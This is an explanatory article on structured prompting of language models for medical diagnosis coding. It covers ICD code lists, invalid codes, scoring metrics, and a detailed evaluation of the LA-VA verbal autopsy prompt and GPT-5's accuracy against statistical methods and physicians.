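# Structured prompting of language models for medical diagnosis coding: fixed label lists, causal and temporal instructions, and short rationales

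## What is diagnosis coding, and why give a language model a fixed list?

Diagnosis coding means assigning one or more labels from a fixed medical classification to a patient record or a death. In most hospitals, trained coders do this after the patient has gone home. They read the discharge summary, which is the doctor's account of the stay, and translate the conditions in it into codes, usually from the World Health Organization's (WHO) International Classification of Diseases (ICD). The ICD began in 1900 as a system for recording causes of death, according to *xMICD* (2026), a paper on handling the codes in machine learning.

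Death statistics still rely on the ICD, but its codes have other uses too. American insurers require diagnosis codes before they pay, according to Hartnett, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information*. Governments use the codes to plan services and monitor quality, and researchers use them to compile disease statistics. Errors have financial, legal and clinical consequences, according to *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025). Coding is also slow, taking about 30 minutes for an average inpatient case according to *Code Like Humans* (2025). People have therefore long wanted to automate it, and have recently tried to do so with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

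### What a coder does

Take a short invented note. A man with alcohol dependence comes into hospital with alcoholic cirrhosis of the liver, without ascites (fluid in the abdomen). He has type 2 diabetes, for which he takes insulin, and high blood pressure. An American coder would turn this into five codes:

- K70.30, alcoholic cirrhosis of the liver without ascites
- F10.20, alcohol dependence, uncomplicated
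- E11.9, type 2 diabetes without complications
- Z79.4, long-term use of insulin
- I10, high blood pressure

In *Developing an ICD-10 Coding Assistant*, Puts (2025) uses cirrhosis to illustrate how a coder finds a code. The coder looks up the lead term, "cirrhosis", in the classification's alphabetical index, where the subentries "liver" and "alcoholic" lead to K70.30. The coder then checks that code in the tabular list, which gives the codes in order with their instructions. An instruction at K70 requires an additional code for alcohol dependence if the patient has it.

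Real records are longer. *Tasks over Application Manuals* (2026) works through a discharge summary for a patient with newly diagnosed prostate cancer that had spread, whose opioid painkillers had caused constipation. The reference answer has 17 codes, and each diagnosis must be looked up separately in the index and the tabular list. One of the codes is K59.00, constipation of unspecified type, but ICD-10-CM, the American version of the classification, also has a code for drug-induced constipation, K59.03, which looks like the better fit. Reference answers are human judgements, which matters when a model is scored against them.

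### The classifications and their sizes

The tenth revision, ICD-10, has more than 12,000 codes. Countries extend it, and one such extension, ICD-10-CM (for "clinical modification"), is much larger. Hartnett and colleagues obtained 74,719 codes from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which is the size of the 2026 release. The 2027 release, which took effect on 1 October 2026, added 190 billable codes and removed 30, for a total of 74,879, according to HCC Buddy's *FY2027 ICD-10-CM* (2026), a coding-software vendor's comparison of the official files.

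Most of that bulk comes from the detail in the codes. The first three characters of a code name a category, and later characters add cause, site, severity or side of the body. A seventh character can record whether this is the first visit for the problem. In S52.001A, "S" marks an injury, "S52" a fracture of the forearm, and the rest specifies the fracture and the visit. The codes form a tree, and only codes with no subdivisions are billable. K70.3 is subdivided, so a coder must choose K70.30 or K70.31.

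| Classification | Main use | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| ICD-10 | Death and illness statistics worldwide | Over 12,000 codes |
| ICD-10-CM | Diagnoses on US records and insurance claims | 74,719 codes (2026), 74,879 (2027) |
| SNOMED CT | Detailed entries in electronic health records | Several hundred thousand concepts |
| ICPC-2 | Symptoms and diagnoses in general practice | About 700 codes |
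| Cause-of-death lists for verbal autopsy | Estimating what people die of | 6 to 34 labels |

SNOMED CT is more a terminology than a statistical classification, and it covers procedures, organisms and findings as well as diseases. ICPC-2, the International Classification of Primary Care, is by contrast a short list suited to family doctors, who often see a symptom before anyone can name its cause. The WHO has moved to ICD-11, whose latest release was in February 2026, but American diagnosis coding still uses ICD-10-CM.

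### Verbal autopsy

The shortest lists in the table are for verbal autopsy, an interview with relatives or carers used to infer a cause of death when no doctor certified one. An interviewer asks set questions about the final illness, such as whether there was fever, how long a cough lasted, or whether there had been an injury. Often the relative also tells the story in their own words. Physicians or a statistical program then assign a cause. An interview cannot distinguish causes as finely as laboratory tests or scans can, so the list is short and usually includes residual (catch-all) categories such as "Other Infectious Diseases". The cause assigned to any one death may well be wrong, but the main purpose is to estimate the share of deaths due to each cause in a population, which health authorities in poorer countries often cannot learn any other way. Chen and McCormick (2025), in *LAVA*,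 tested a language model on this task with records of 7,580 adults, 1,960 children and 2,438 newborns. Their pipeline, LA-VA, is the main example in the sections that follow.

### How a model produces a code that does not exist

Older coding software scores every code in a fixed list and keeps those that score above a threshold, so it can pick the wrong code but cannot invent one. A language model writes codes as text, so it can produce codes that don't exist (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?*).

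The model generates its answer in tokens, short runs of characters that may be a word, part of a word or a few digits. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything generated so far. The software selects one token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. For a prompt *x* and an answer made of tokens *y₁*, *y₂* and so on up to *yₙ*, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

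P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y₁* | *x*) × P(*y₂* | *x*, *y₁*) × … × P(*yₙ* | *x*, *y₁*, …, *yₙ₋₁*)

This product includes no check against the list of real codes. For example, a model that splits K70.30 into "K", "70", "." and "30" might complete "K70." with "50", because many other codes end that way. K70.50 looks like a real code in the right category, but it does not exist. Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues (2024) argue in *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders* that these splits make the problem worse, because they ignore the classification's structure and so hide it from the model.

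A language model can produce non-existent codes even without randomness, because the most probable string may not be a real code. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token, and at zero the model always takes the most probable one. In *Hybrid-Code v2*, a paper about his own coding system, Yunguo Yu measured a 9% rate of non-existent codes from GPT-4 at temperature zero.

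Models of that period also made mistakes in the opposite direction, from code to meaning. In *Can Large Language Models abstract Medical Coded Language?*, Lee and Lindsey (2024) mixed real codes with fake ones, made for instance by changing a final digit, and asked eight models to name only the real ones. Seven scored zero at rejecting the fakes, and GPT-4 rejected them about 36% of the time.

Models can also produce outdated codes because the classification changes every year. Until the end of September 2026, I42.0 was a billable code for dilated cardiomyopathy, a disease in which the heart muscle stretches and weakens. In the 2027 release, it became a heading above three new codes. A model that learned its codes from older text can still produce I42.0, even though it is no longer billable.

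### Invalid codes, and valid but wrong ones

The obvious remedy is to give the model the label set, which is the complete list of categories or codes allowed as answers. How much this helps depends on the kind of error.

An invalid code is an answer outside the label set. A valid but wrong code is in the label set and does not fit the case. If *C* is the label set, *Y* the set of codes that truly apply to a record and *Ŷ* the set the model returns, the invalid codes are the members of *Ŷ* that are missing from *C*. The valid but wrong codes are in both *Ŷ* and *C* and missing from *Y*. (Yu calls an invalid code a "Type I" hallucination.)

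A short program can find every invalid code by comparing the answer with the list, but finding a valid code that is wrong also requires the patient's record. In the invented note, K70.50 fails the check, but K70.31 passes because it is the real code for alcoholic cirrhosis with ascites, and only the words "without ascites" in the note rule it out. Errors that break coding rules can be subtler. Puts notes that insulin on a medication list is not enough evidence to code diabetes, because doctors also prescribe it for other conditions. In American outpatient care, coders must leave out a disease that the doctor only suspects, even if the note mentions it. A model that coded diabetes or the suspected disease in these cases would still return a valid code.

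People make the same kind of mistake. Hartnett and colleagues illustrate how specific ICD-10-CM can be with W61.69XD, which they describe as the code for being struck by a duck. That code is actually for other contact with a duck, and the code for being struck is W61.62XD. A fixed list of ICD-10-CM codes would not have caught this mistake, because it would include both.

In the best-known early test of language models at coding, Soroush and colleagues gave general models from 2023 the standard descriptions of 15,950 ICD-10-CM codes and asked for the matching codes. GPT-4 did best, returning exactly the right code 33.9% of the time. Of its wrong answers, 18.5% were codes that did not exist, 12.7% were headings too broad to bill, and 68.8% were real, billable codes that did not match the description. Checking its answers against the list of billable codes would therefore have caught 31.2% of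 the errors. Those models are long out of date, and later sections report current results.

Software can be made to remove every invalid code, but that doesn't supply the correct code. If it deletes K70.50, the record has no code for cirrhosis. If the model has the list in its prompt and picks again, it may choose K70.30 or K70.31. Having the alternatives side by side may well help it choose correctly, but that has to be measured. The size of the list also matters. Thirty-four causes of death fit in a few lines of a prompt, while Puts estimates that the descriptions of all ICD-10 diagnosis codes take up around 2.5 million tokens.

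### How to score the answers

Most studies report precision, recall and F1. In an example with invented counts, a model and a human coder each review 100 records and decide whether E11.9, type 2 diabetes without complications, applies.

| | Coder assigns E11.9 | Coder does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model assigns E11.9 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Model does not | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

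Precision is the share of the model's assignments that are right, here 20 out of 30, or 0.67. Recall is the share of the correct assignments that the model found, here 20 out of 25, or 0.80. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.73, and drops sharply if either is low. None of the three uses the 65 records where both sides left the code out. With some 75,000 codes, almost every code is absent from almost every record, so a program that never assigned a code would be right on nearly every decision.

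F1 can be averaged over many codes in two ways. Micro-averaged F1 pools the counts for all codes, so common conditions dominate. Macro-averaged F1 averages the scores of the individual codes, so a rare disease weighs as much as high blood pressure. The two can differ widely. In Wang and colleagues' comparison on discharge summaries from a Boston hospital, the strongest of the older classifiers reached a micro F1 of 59.7% and a macro F1 of 28.3% over the full set of codes.

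These figures can leave out invalid codes. Wang and colleagues exclude them before scoring, which is reasonable for comparing models but inflates precision. If a model returns three correct codes, one valid but wrong code and one invented code, its precision is 0.60 when the invented code counts and 0.75 when it does not. A low error rate in a published table may therefore be a poor guide to how often users would see codes that do not exist.

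Kappa measures agreement between two coders, or between a model and a coder, after allowing for chance. In the table, the model and the coder agree on 85 of 100 records. The model assigns the code 30% of the time and the coder 25%, so guessing at those rates would produce agreement on 0.30 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.60 of the records. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, here (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or about 0.63. A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than guessing. In the study by Soroush and colleagues, two physicians graded how close the models' ICD-10-CM codes came in meaning to the right ones. Their kappa was 0.596, which the researchers call moderate.

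Disagreement among human coders also limits what a score against human codes can show. Puts worked with 1,000 Spanish clinical cases on which professional annotators had agreed for 88.6% of diagnoses. That figure is raw agreement, so it cannot be compared directly with a kappa. It suggests that once a model errs as rarely as the annotators disagreed, further gains may reflect one team's habits as much as better coding.

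## What does a structured coding prompt contain, and how well did one perform?

A structured coding prompt gives the model a label set, a role, rules for reasoning, worked examples and an answer format. Chen and McCormick published the prompt template for LA-VA, their verbal autopsy pipeline, with filled-in versions for adults, children and neonates (babies under 28 days old). They also tested the pipeline on deaths whose causes hospitals had established.

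### The template, part by part

The system prompt stays the same for every death in an age group. The case follows in a fixed layout: the person's age, sex and site, the answers to the symptom questions, the relative's narrative, and a short note on access to care. Chen and McCormick intend the template to restrict answers to valid categories, encourage consistent diagnostic reasoning, and make the output transparent and reproducible.

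The opening line gives the model the role of an "experienced verbal-autopsy coder" who specialises in deaths of the relevant age group. None of the three aims covers this line, and it is not otherwise explained.

The prompt then gives the model three numbered tasks: think step by step but keep that text hidden, output one cause from the allowed list, and add a one-sentence rationale. The rationale, included for transparency, must cite the main clues about timing, the immediate mechanism of death, and how the model weighed other illnesses or injuries. Chen and McCormick did not score the rationales, so nobody knows how many were accurate or whether they reflected what produced the label.

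The allowed causes follow as a plain list of names, taken from the study that supplied the data and from WHO lists. The names have no definitions, so it is unclear which diseases belong under "Other Cardiovascular Diseases". The list also has no label for an undetermined cause, although physicians who read verbal autopsies often need one. Marston, Chung and colleagues found in *Evaluating the performance of verbal autopsy for assigning cause of death* that physicians in rural Malawi could assign no cause to 17% of the men and 21% of the women who died of illness aged 80 or over. LA-VA has to name a cause even in cases like these. Chen and McCormick describe no software that would block an answer from outside the list, and they do not report how many such answers they got.

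The analysis framework is a set of short instructions for getting from the interview to a label. The model should build an internal timeline from onset through progression to death, distinguish the underlying cause from its complications, use explicit criteria to separate similar conditions, and weigh what is common in the region against the details of the case. For injuries, it should judge whether someone intended harm, because the adult list includes Suicide and Homicide as well as Drowning, Falls, Fires and Poisonings.

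A separate block of the prompt, which varies by age group, gives criteria for telling similar conditions apart. For adults, crushing chest pain and collapse with onset in under an hour indicate a heart attack, while long-standing breathlessness or swelling and a gradual decline indicate other cardiovascular disease. Chronic wasting and opportunistic infections indicate AIDS, while a cough of more than two weeks, night sweats and coughing up blood indicate tuberculosis. These are textbook contrasts, but many people with AIDS die of tuberculosis, and the printed criteria include no rule for that case. The paper contains only samples of this guidance and cites an Appendix Z for the rest, but its appendices stop at C.

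The template's "primary cause hierarchy" has three levels: the immediate mechanism (what acutely stopped the heart or breathing), the underlying disease that led to it, and contributing factors that made things worse. The template does not specify which level supplies the label. If a man with AIDS dies of pneumonia, the first level gives Pneumonia and the second gives AIDS, and both are on the adult list. Death statistics normally count the underlying cause, so putting the immediate mechanism first may not fit the official rules.

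Each version ends with a worked example, a short case with its label and rationale. In the adult version, a 55-year-old man in Mexico has sudden chest pain for less than an hour, clutches his chest at work and collapses. The label is Acute Myocardial Infarction, the medical name for a heart attack. The case matches the criterion for heart attacks almost exactly, so it probably adds little. The rationale ends with "diabetes noted but not terminal", although the printed case doesn't mention diabetes. Perhaps someone shortened the case and left the rationale unchanged. If the model received the example in this form, the only sample rationale it saw included a fact that was not in the record, and it may have learned to do the same.

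The child example has a different weakness. A three-year-old in rural Tanzania has a fever for three days, then convulsions, and loses consciousness. The label is Malaria, and the rationale is that the fever came and went and malaria is endemic there. Meningitis, also on the child list, can cause the same symptoms, so the label depends largely on location. Considering location is epidemiologically reasonable, but the example could lead the model to assign malaria too often in places where it is common.

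| | Adults | Children | Neonates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed causes | 34 | 21 | 6 |
| Residual categories among them | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Emphasis of the framework | Timeline, complications, intent behind injuries | Vaccination, nutrition, environmental hazards | Time since birth, delivery, birth weight |
| Sample criterion | Heart attack or other cardiovascular disease | Pneumonia or sepsis | Birth asphyxia or preterm delivery |
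| Worked example | Heart attack | Malaria | Birth asphyxia |

The role, the tasks and the hierarchy barely change between versions, which makes the template easy to extend. Chen and McCormick count this as a strength, since LCVA, the main statistical model they compared it with, does not handle neonates. However, the template does not suit every label. One of the six neonatal labels is Stillbirth, for which it makes little sense to trace a timeline from onset to death or weigh other illnesses.

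Chen and McCormick tested only the complete template. They did not run an ablation, the usual way to find out what each part contributes, by removing the criteria, the hierarchy or the example and rerunning the same deaths. Their results therefore reflect the combination of the prompt, the model and the interview text. Chen and McCormick also suggest that a prompt could explain how people in different regions describe the same symptom, which might help a model adapt without retraining. The printed template has no such notes, so that idea remains untested.

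### The deaths and the rival methods

The data come from the Population Health Metrics Research Consortium (PHMRC), which collected interviews between 2007 and 2010 to validate verbal autopsy methods. Chen and McCormick used 11,978 deaths from six sites: Mexico City, Dar es Salaam and Pemba Island in Tanzania, Bohol in the Philippines, and the Indian states of Andhra Pradesh and Uttar Pradesh. According to *Bayesian Nested Latent Class Models for Cause-of-Death Assignment using Verbal Autopsies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2021), all the adult deaths in the dataset occurred in health facilities, where laboratory tests, pathology and imaging established the cause.

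Those hospital records make it possible to measure accuracy, but they also make the sample unlike the home deaths for which verbal autopsy exists. Jha, Kumar and colleagues argue in *Automated versus physician assignment of cause of death for verbal autopsies*, a 2019 randomised trial, that the PHMRC deaths differ from unattended ones in education, in the pathogens involved and in the link between symptoms and causes. Relatives of someone who had been in hospital may also have heard a diagnosis there that they can repeat to the interviewer.

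Chen and McCormick held out one site at a time, trained the rival methods on the other five, and scored every method on the held-out site, repeating this for all six. The procedure imitates real use, where no local deaths with known causes are available for training. GPT-5 needed no such training and used the other five sites only for calibration. Its original training data may have included some of the test records, since the PHMRC data are publicly available. Holding out a site cannot rule this out, and Chen and McCormick report no check for it.

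Most older algorithms for verbal autopsy work from the yes/no answers and ignore the narrative. InterVA, one of the most common, relies on doctors' estimates of how often each cause produces each symptom, and combines them by Bayes' rule:

P(cause | answers) ∝ P(cause) × P(answer 1 | cause) × P(answer 2 | cause) × …

This product treats the answers as independent once the cause is known, but they rarely are. People who die of heart failure often have both breathlessness and swollen legs, so the formula counts nearly the same evidence twice. InSilicoVA, another common algorithm, makes the same assumption, but it estimates each person's cause of death together with the share of deaths from each cause in the population, and it gives a measure of uncertainty for both.

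LCVA, which Li and colleagues built, loosens the assumption. It divides each cause into hidden subtypes, up to ten in their tests, each with its own probabilities for 168 yes/no symptoms. If λₖ is the share of subtype *k* among deaths from cause *c*, then

P(answers | *c*) = Σₖ λₖ × P(answer 1 | *c*, *k*) × P(answer 2 | *c*, *k*) × …

Answers are independent within a subtype but can be correlated across the whole cause. The shares λₖ may differ between sites, and for a new site LCVA estimates them as a blend of the shares at the training sites. When Li and colleagues held out Pemba, the model estimated that Dar es Salaam was the most similar site, which is plausible because both are in Tanzania.

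Chen and McCormick also built a classifier on text embeddings. A commercial embedding model converted each questionnaire and narrative into a list of 1,024 numbers, and they trained a logistic regression for each cause on those lists. They combined the methods with a weighted average and, separately, with a second model trained on the others' probabilities.

### How often the first answer was right

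Top-1 accuracy is the share of deaths where a method's first choice matches the true cause. GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced, averaged 48.6% for adults, 50.5% for children and 53.5% for neonates, according to the abstract. Chen and McCormick report a gain of 5 to 10% over traditional methods. In Li and colleagues' adult tests on the same dataset, LCVA's accuracy ranged from 25% to 47% across sites and model versions.

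The neonatal figure of 53.5% does not match the paper's appendix, where GPT-5's accuracy for neonates ranges from about 62% to 82% across the six sites and averages about 70%. No weighting of the six site figures can give 53.5%, so either that figure or the appendix figures must be wrong or must describe a different set of predictions. The higher range seems more plausible for a list of only six causes, but the paper doesn't include enough information to confirm this.

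Combining methods did not reliably help. For children, the weighted average had the same top-1 accuracy as the embedding classifier alone at every site, even though GPT-5 was more accurate than the classifier at five of the six. The exception was Pemba, where the classifier scored 62% and GPT-5 scored 50%. The average's top-5 accuracy, the share of deaths where the true cause was among its five highest-ranked causes, was close to GPT-5's and above the classifier's at every site. The classifier seems to have determined the average's first choice, while GPT-5 influenced only the ranks below it. Chen and McCormick do not explain why.

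Averages also hide large differences between causes. The table gives GPT-5's lowest and highest top-1 accuracy at any site for ten adult causes.

| True cause (adults) | Lowest site | Highest site |
|---|---|---|
| Maternal | 65% | 94% |
| Stroke | 50% | 84% |
| Road traffic | 39% | 94% |
| Tuberculosis | 35% | 83% |
| Cirrhosis | 30% | 87% |
| Other cardiovascular diseases | 15% | 59% |
| Pneumonia | 12% | 38% |
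| Other infectious diseases | 8% | 67% |
| Other non-communicable diseases | 3% | 29% |
| Acute myocardial infarction | 0% | 65% |

GPT-5 did best on causes of death with a distinctive story. Overall, it identified more than 90% of maternal deaths, about 85% of breast cancers and 73% of road deaths. It did badly on heart attacks at most sites, even though the prompt has both a criterion and a worked example for them. Accuracy might have been lower still without the criterion, but a clear rule is not enough when the interview lacks the detail the rule depends on. For example, a relative who was not present may not know how long the chest pain lasted.

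Results were poor for the residual categories at almost every site. "Other Non-communicable Diseases" stayed below 30% at every site and was right only 3% of the time in Uttar Pradesh. The equivalent label for children, "Other Defined Causes of Child Deaths", ranged from 0% to 35%. A residual category has no symptoms of its own, so to choose it correctly, a model has to reject every named cause on the list. A death from a rare kidney or bowel disease will usually resemble one of those causes. The template doesn't explain when to use a residual label, which matters because Li and colleagues list other non-communicable diseases among the six most common causes of adult death in Pemba.

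In Uttar Pradesh, GPT-5 identified only 15% of drownings and 13% of fire deaths among adults, but 97% and 93% among children. The narratives were about equally long, averaging 57 words for adults and 50 for children. Chen and McCormick don't explain the gap, but the label set may be responsible. The adult list includes Suicide, Homicide and Other Injuries, so a drowned adult can fall under several labels, and the instruction to assess intent may lead the model to the wrong one. The only competing label on the child list is Violent Death. Checking which labels the model chose instead would test this explanation.

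Accuracy rose with narrative length, from 49.4% for narratives under 250 characters to 54.1% for those up to 500, 58.0% for those up to 1,000, and 63.2% beyond that. Interviewers should probably write more down, but this comparison does not prove it, because length partly reflects site. Narratives for adults averaged 175 words in Bohol and 12 in Dar es Salaam, and sites also differ in their causes of death and the quality of their interviews. These figures cover 10,466 cases rather than 11,978, a difference Chen and McCormick do not explain.

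### Estimating the shares of deaths

Errors on individual deaths can cancel out in the population shares that verbal autopsy mainly serves to estimate. If a model calls ten malaria deaths pneumonia and ten pneumonia deaths malaria, its estimates for both are still right. The standard score is CSMF accuracy, where CSMF stands for cause-specific mortality fraction, the share of deaths due to one cause. If πc is the true share of cause *c* and π̂c the estimated share,

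CSMF accuracy = 1 − Σc |π̂c − πc| / (2 × (1 − min πc))

The numerator is the sum of the errors over all causes. The denominator is the largest possible error, which occurs when a method assigns every death to the rarest cause. A score of 1 therefore means a perfect estimate, and a score of 0 means the worst possible one.

On this measure, GPT-5's uncalibrated answers were not clearly better than LCVA's, so Chen and McCormick added a calibration step. They had the model return up to five ranked causes for each death, with a confidence level of high, medium or low. The first cause receives a weight α₁, the second α₂, and so on to α₅, and no weight may exceed the one before it. The weights sum to at most 1, and any remainder is divided among the causes the model did not name, in proportion to how common they are at the training sites. A linear program chooses the weights that bring the average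 result at the training sites as close as possible to the true share of deaths from each cause there. Each confidence level has its own weights.

The printed prompt calls for one label and no confidence level, so it cannot have produced this data by itself. Chen and McCormick either used a different version or added an instruction they did not print.

In an invented example of calibration with three causes and only one ranked answer per death, malaria causes 50% of deaths at the training sites, pneumonia 25% and other infections 25%, but the model's answers come to 70%, 15% and 15%. The best weight is α₁ = 0.6. A death that the model labels malaria then counts as 0.6 of a malaria death, and the remaining 0.4 splits evenly between the other two causes because they are equally common in training. A death labelled pneumonia counts as 0.6 pneumonia, 0.27 malaria and 0.13 other infections, because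 malaria is twice as common as other infections in training. These weights reproduce the true shares at the training sites exactly.

Now apply the same weights to two new sites.

| | Malaria | Pneumonia | Other infections | CSMF accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A, true shares | 50% | 30% | 20% | |
| Site A, model's answers | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.75 |
| Site A, after calibration | 50% | 27% | 23% | 0.97 |
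| Site B, true shares | 10% | 30% | 60% | |
| Site B, model's answers | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.89 |
| Site B, after calibration | 33% | 29% | 38% | 0.74 |

The errors in the model's answers at site A are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, which sum to 0.4. The rarest cause has a share of 0.2, so the score is 1 − 0.4 / (2 × 0.8) = 0.75. Calibration raises it to 0.97 because site A resembles the training sites and the model makes the same kind of mistake there. At site B, which has little malaria, the model had estimated the shares fairly well, but calibration moved deaths into malaria because malaria was common elsewhere.

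In the actual results for adults, calibration helped at five sites and hurt at one.

| Site | GPT-5, raw | GPT-5, calibrated | LCVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andhra Pradesh | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bohol | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Dar es Salaam | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Mexico City | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Pemba | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Uttar Pradesh | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Mean | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

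The raw GPT-5 answers beat LCVA at three sites and lost at the other three. After calibration, GPT-5 led everywhere except Uttar Pradesh. Calibration lowered the score at Pemba from 0.58 to 0.53, although Chen and McCormick describe its gains as consistent. The likely reason, based on Li and colleagues, is that the shares of deaths by cause are similar at most PHMRC sites but different at Pemba, which makes Pemba the site most like site B. Pemba is also the smallest of the six, so some of the drop could be chance.

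The mean of 0.77 is therefore hard to apply to a new country. It comes from five similar sites and one that differs, and a health ministry adopting the method would not know in advance which kind its country resembled. One alternative is to calibrate against a sample of local deaths with known causes. Li and colleagues point out that such samples are usually impractical where verbal autopsy is needed, and that researchers using small samples have had to group causes into a few broad categories.

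GPT-5's advantage also depends on the method it is compared with. The versions of LCVA that Li and colleagues tested scored between 0.57 and 0.65 at Pemba, well above the 0.46 in the LA-VA comparison, and Chen and McCormick do not explain the gap. At its best, LCVA would have scored higher there than GPT-5, with or without calibration. An older statistical method, the Bayesian factor model, scored 0.79 in Mexico City and 0.82 in Andhra Pradesh in the same tests by Li and colleagues, better than raw GPT-5 and slightly worse than calibrated GPT-5. The case for GPT-5 is therefore much stronger for individual deaths than for population shares.

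### Physicians, older algorithms and later tests

Whether 49% accuracy for adults is good depends on the alternatives, and the usual one is to have two physicians read each interview. In the trial by Jha and colleagues, which covered 9,374 deaths in 117 Indian villages, two physicians working independently with 18 categories chose the same cause for 83% of adult deaths. In the study by Marston and colleagues in Malawi, physicians disagreed on the specific cause in 44.1% of 2,378 deaths, but on the broad group, such as infectious or non-communicable disease, in only 18.0%. Disagreement on the specific cause rose to 53.6% for people aged 80 or over.

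Neither figure is an accuracy rate. Two physicians can agree and both be wrong, especially when they read the same interview and it has little detail, so 83% agreement does not mean that physicians would code the PHMRC deaths more accurately than GPT-5. Chen and McCormick did not have physicians code the same records, so their study has no direct comparison.

Older algorithms agree with one another much less than physicians do. Jha and colleagues ran five of them on the same 4,393 adult deaths, and on average a pair agreed on the cause of an individual death 30% of the time. The closest pair, InterVA-4 and a version of InSilicoVA that used InterVA's probabilities, agreed on 67%. InSilicoVA trained on the PHMRC data attributed 28% of adult deaths to road accidents, while physicians attributed about 6%. The trial also compared the share of deaths assigned to each cause with the physicians'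 results, using a measure identical to CSMF accuracy. Six algorithms averaged 62% across all ages, ranging from 45% to 79%. Physicians who coded the same deaths without any narrative reached 84% for adults.

That suggests the physicians' advantage does not come only from reading the narrative. Still, older software mostly does not use the narrative, and Nabukalu, Lutalo and colleagues (2026), in *A comparison of verbal autopsy assignment methods to obtain adult cause-specific mortality*, recommend that future algorithms do. Their study of 1,564 Ugandan records found physicians and algorithms broadly comparable, with some large gaps. For example, InSilicoVA attributed 24.1% of male deaths to infectious causes other than HIV and tuberculosis, compared with 14.8% for physicians.

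Language models can read narratives directly, and others had tried this before LA-VA. Fan, Visokay and colleagues (2024), in *From Narratives to Numbers*, had already studied how to draw valid statistical conclusions from model-predicted causes of death, and Chu (2025), in *Leveraging Language Models and Machine Learning in Verbal Autopsy Analysis*, also worked on the narratives. Two later studies come closer to testing LA-VA's approach, though neither reused its prompt.

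In *Computer assisted verbal autopsy*, Wen, Assalif and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 the narratives of 6,939 deaths in Sierra Leone. They used a one-sentence prompt to request the underlying cause and the most probable ICD-10 code, supplying the person's age, sex, country and narrative. The prompt had no role, label set, criteria, examples or rationale. Software then grouped the codes into 19 categories for adults, 10 for children and 7 for neonates. GPT-5 reached a cause-specific mortality fraction (CSMF) accuracy of 0.90, compared with 0.74 to 0.79 for the older language models and the two algorithms, InterVA-5 and InSilicoVA. Its score for individual deaths, adjusted for chance agreement, was 0.71, compared with 0.44 for both algorithms.

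A one-sentence prompt did well, but its scores aren't directly comparable with those of LA-VA's longer prompt. Wen and colleagues measured agreement with physicians and kept only the 58% of records on which two physicians had independently agreed, which are probably the easier cases. Their categories were also broader than LA-VA's. Running both prompts on the same deaths would show how much the longer one adds. LA-VA also aims for reproducibility, but Wen and colleagues found that GPT-5 did not always return the same code when they repeated identical records, even with settings meant to reduce randomness. Chen and McCormick report no repeat runs.

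*Comparison of verbal autopsy using a large language model* (Carshon-Marsh, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports the strictest test. It used deaths of children under five in six African countries, where specialists had established the causes from needle biopsies, laboratory tests and clinical records. For children aged one month or more, GPT-4o, an older model than GPT-5, reached a CSMF accuracy of 0.36, compared with 0.07 for InSilicoVA and 0.08 for InterVA-5. GPT-4o identified 60 of the 130 malaria deaths, and only 37% of the deaths it labelled as malaria were due to malaria.

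Part of the drop from 0.90 comes from using biopsy as the reference. Physicians and a language model who work from the same interview can make the same mistake and count as agreeing, and a biopsy removes that possibility. The input also accounts for part of the drop. The records had no narratives, so Carshon-Marsh and colleagues used a template to turn the questionnaire answers into sentences, and GPT-4o never saw a relative's own account.

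## Does a list in the prompt keep the model on the list?

Without a list, even strong recent models invent codes. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. The models assigned SNOMED CT codes to phrases in 68 hospital discharge summaries, with 24,087 coded phrases in the reference answers. SNOMED CT is far too large to print in a prompt, so in three of the four settings the models had to produce codes from memory. In the fourth, software retrieved five candidate codes for each phrase and the model picked one.

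| Setting | The model's task | Invalid, share of all outputs | Invalid, share of distinct codes | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases supplied | Code each phrase it receives | 13.6–19.3% | 34.5–52.5% | Not reported |
| Exact positions | Find the phrases, count their character positions, code them | 12.2–18.8% | 19.5–55.0% | 2.2–9.5% |
| Quoted phrases | Find and quote the phrases, code them | 10.9–17.8% | 24.9–34.5% | 31.8–55.3% |
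| Five candidates | Find and quote the phrases, then choose from five codes | 0–0.003% | 0–0.02% | 23.3–25.5% |

The ranges cover the three models, and an invalid code is one missing from the US release of March 2025. The invalid share of all outputs can differ widely from the invalid share of distinct codes. If a model writes the real code for high blood pressure 90 times and ten invented codes once each, 10% of its outputs are invalid, but 91% of its distinct codes are (ten of eleven). The share of all outputs better indicates how often a user would see an invalid code.

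Invented codes were most common for abbreviations of blood tests, such as MCV and RDW. GPT-5.2 often answered these with codes from LOINC, a separate vocabulary for laboratory tests. Nearly all the invented codes would be easy to catch, because a SNOMED CT code ends in a check digit that depends on the other digits. In most settings, more than 99% of the invented codes had the wrong check digit.

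Removing invented codes would still leave many errors. When Born and colleagues supplied the phrases and counted only answers that were real codes, Opus 4.6 matched the reference 52% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 48% and GPT-5.2 35%. All three models invented more codes in this setting than when they quoted phrases themselves. This may be because the prompt required exactly one code per phrase, whereas a model that picks its own phrases can skip a hard one.

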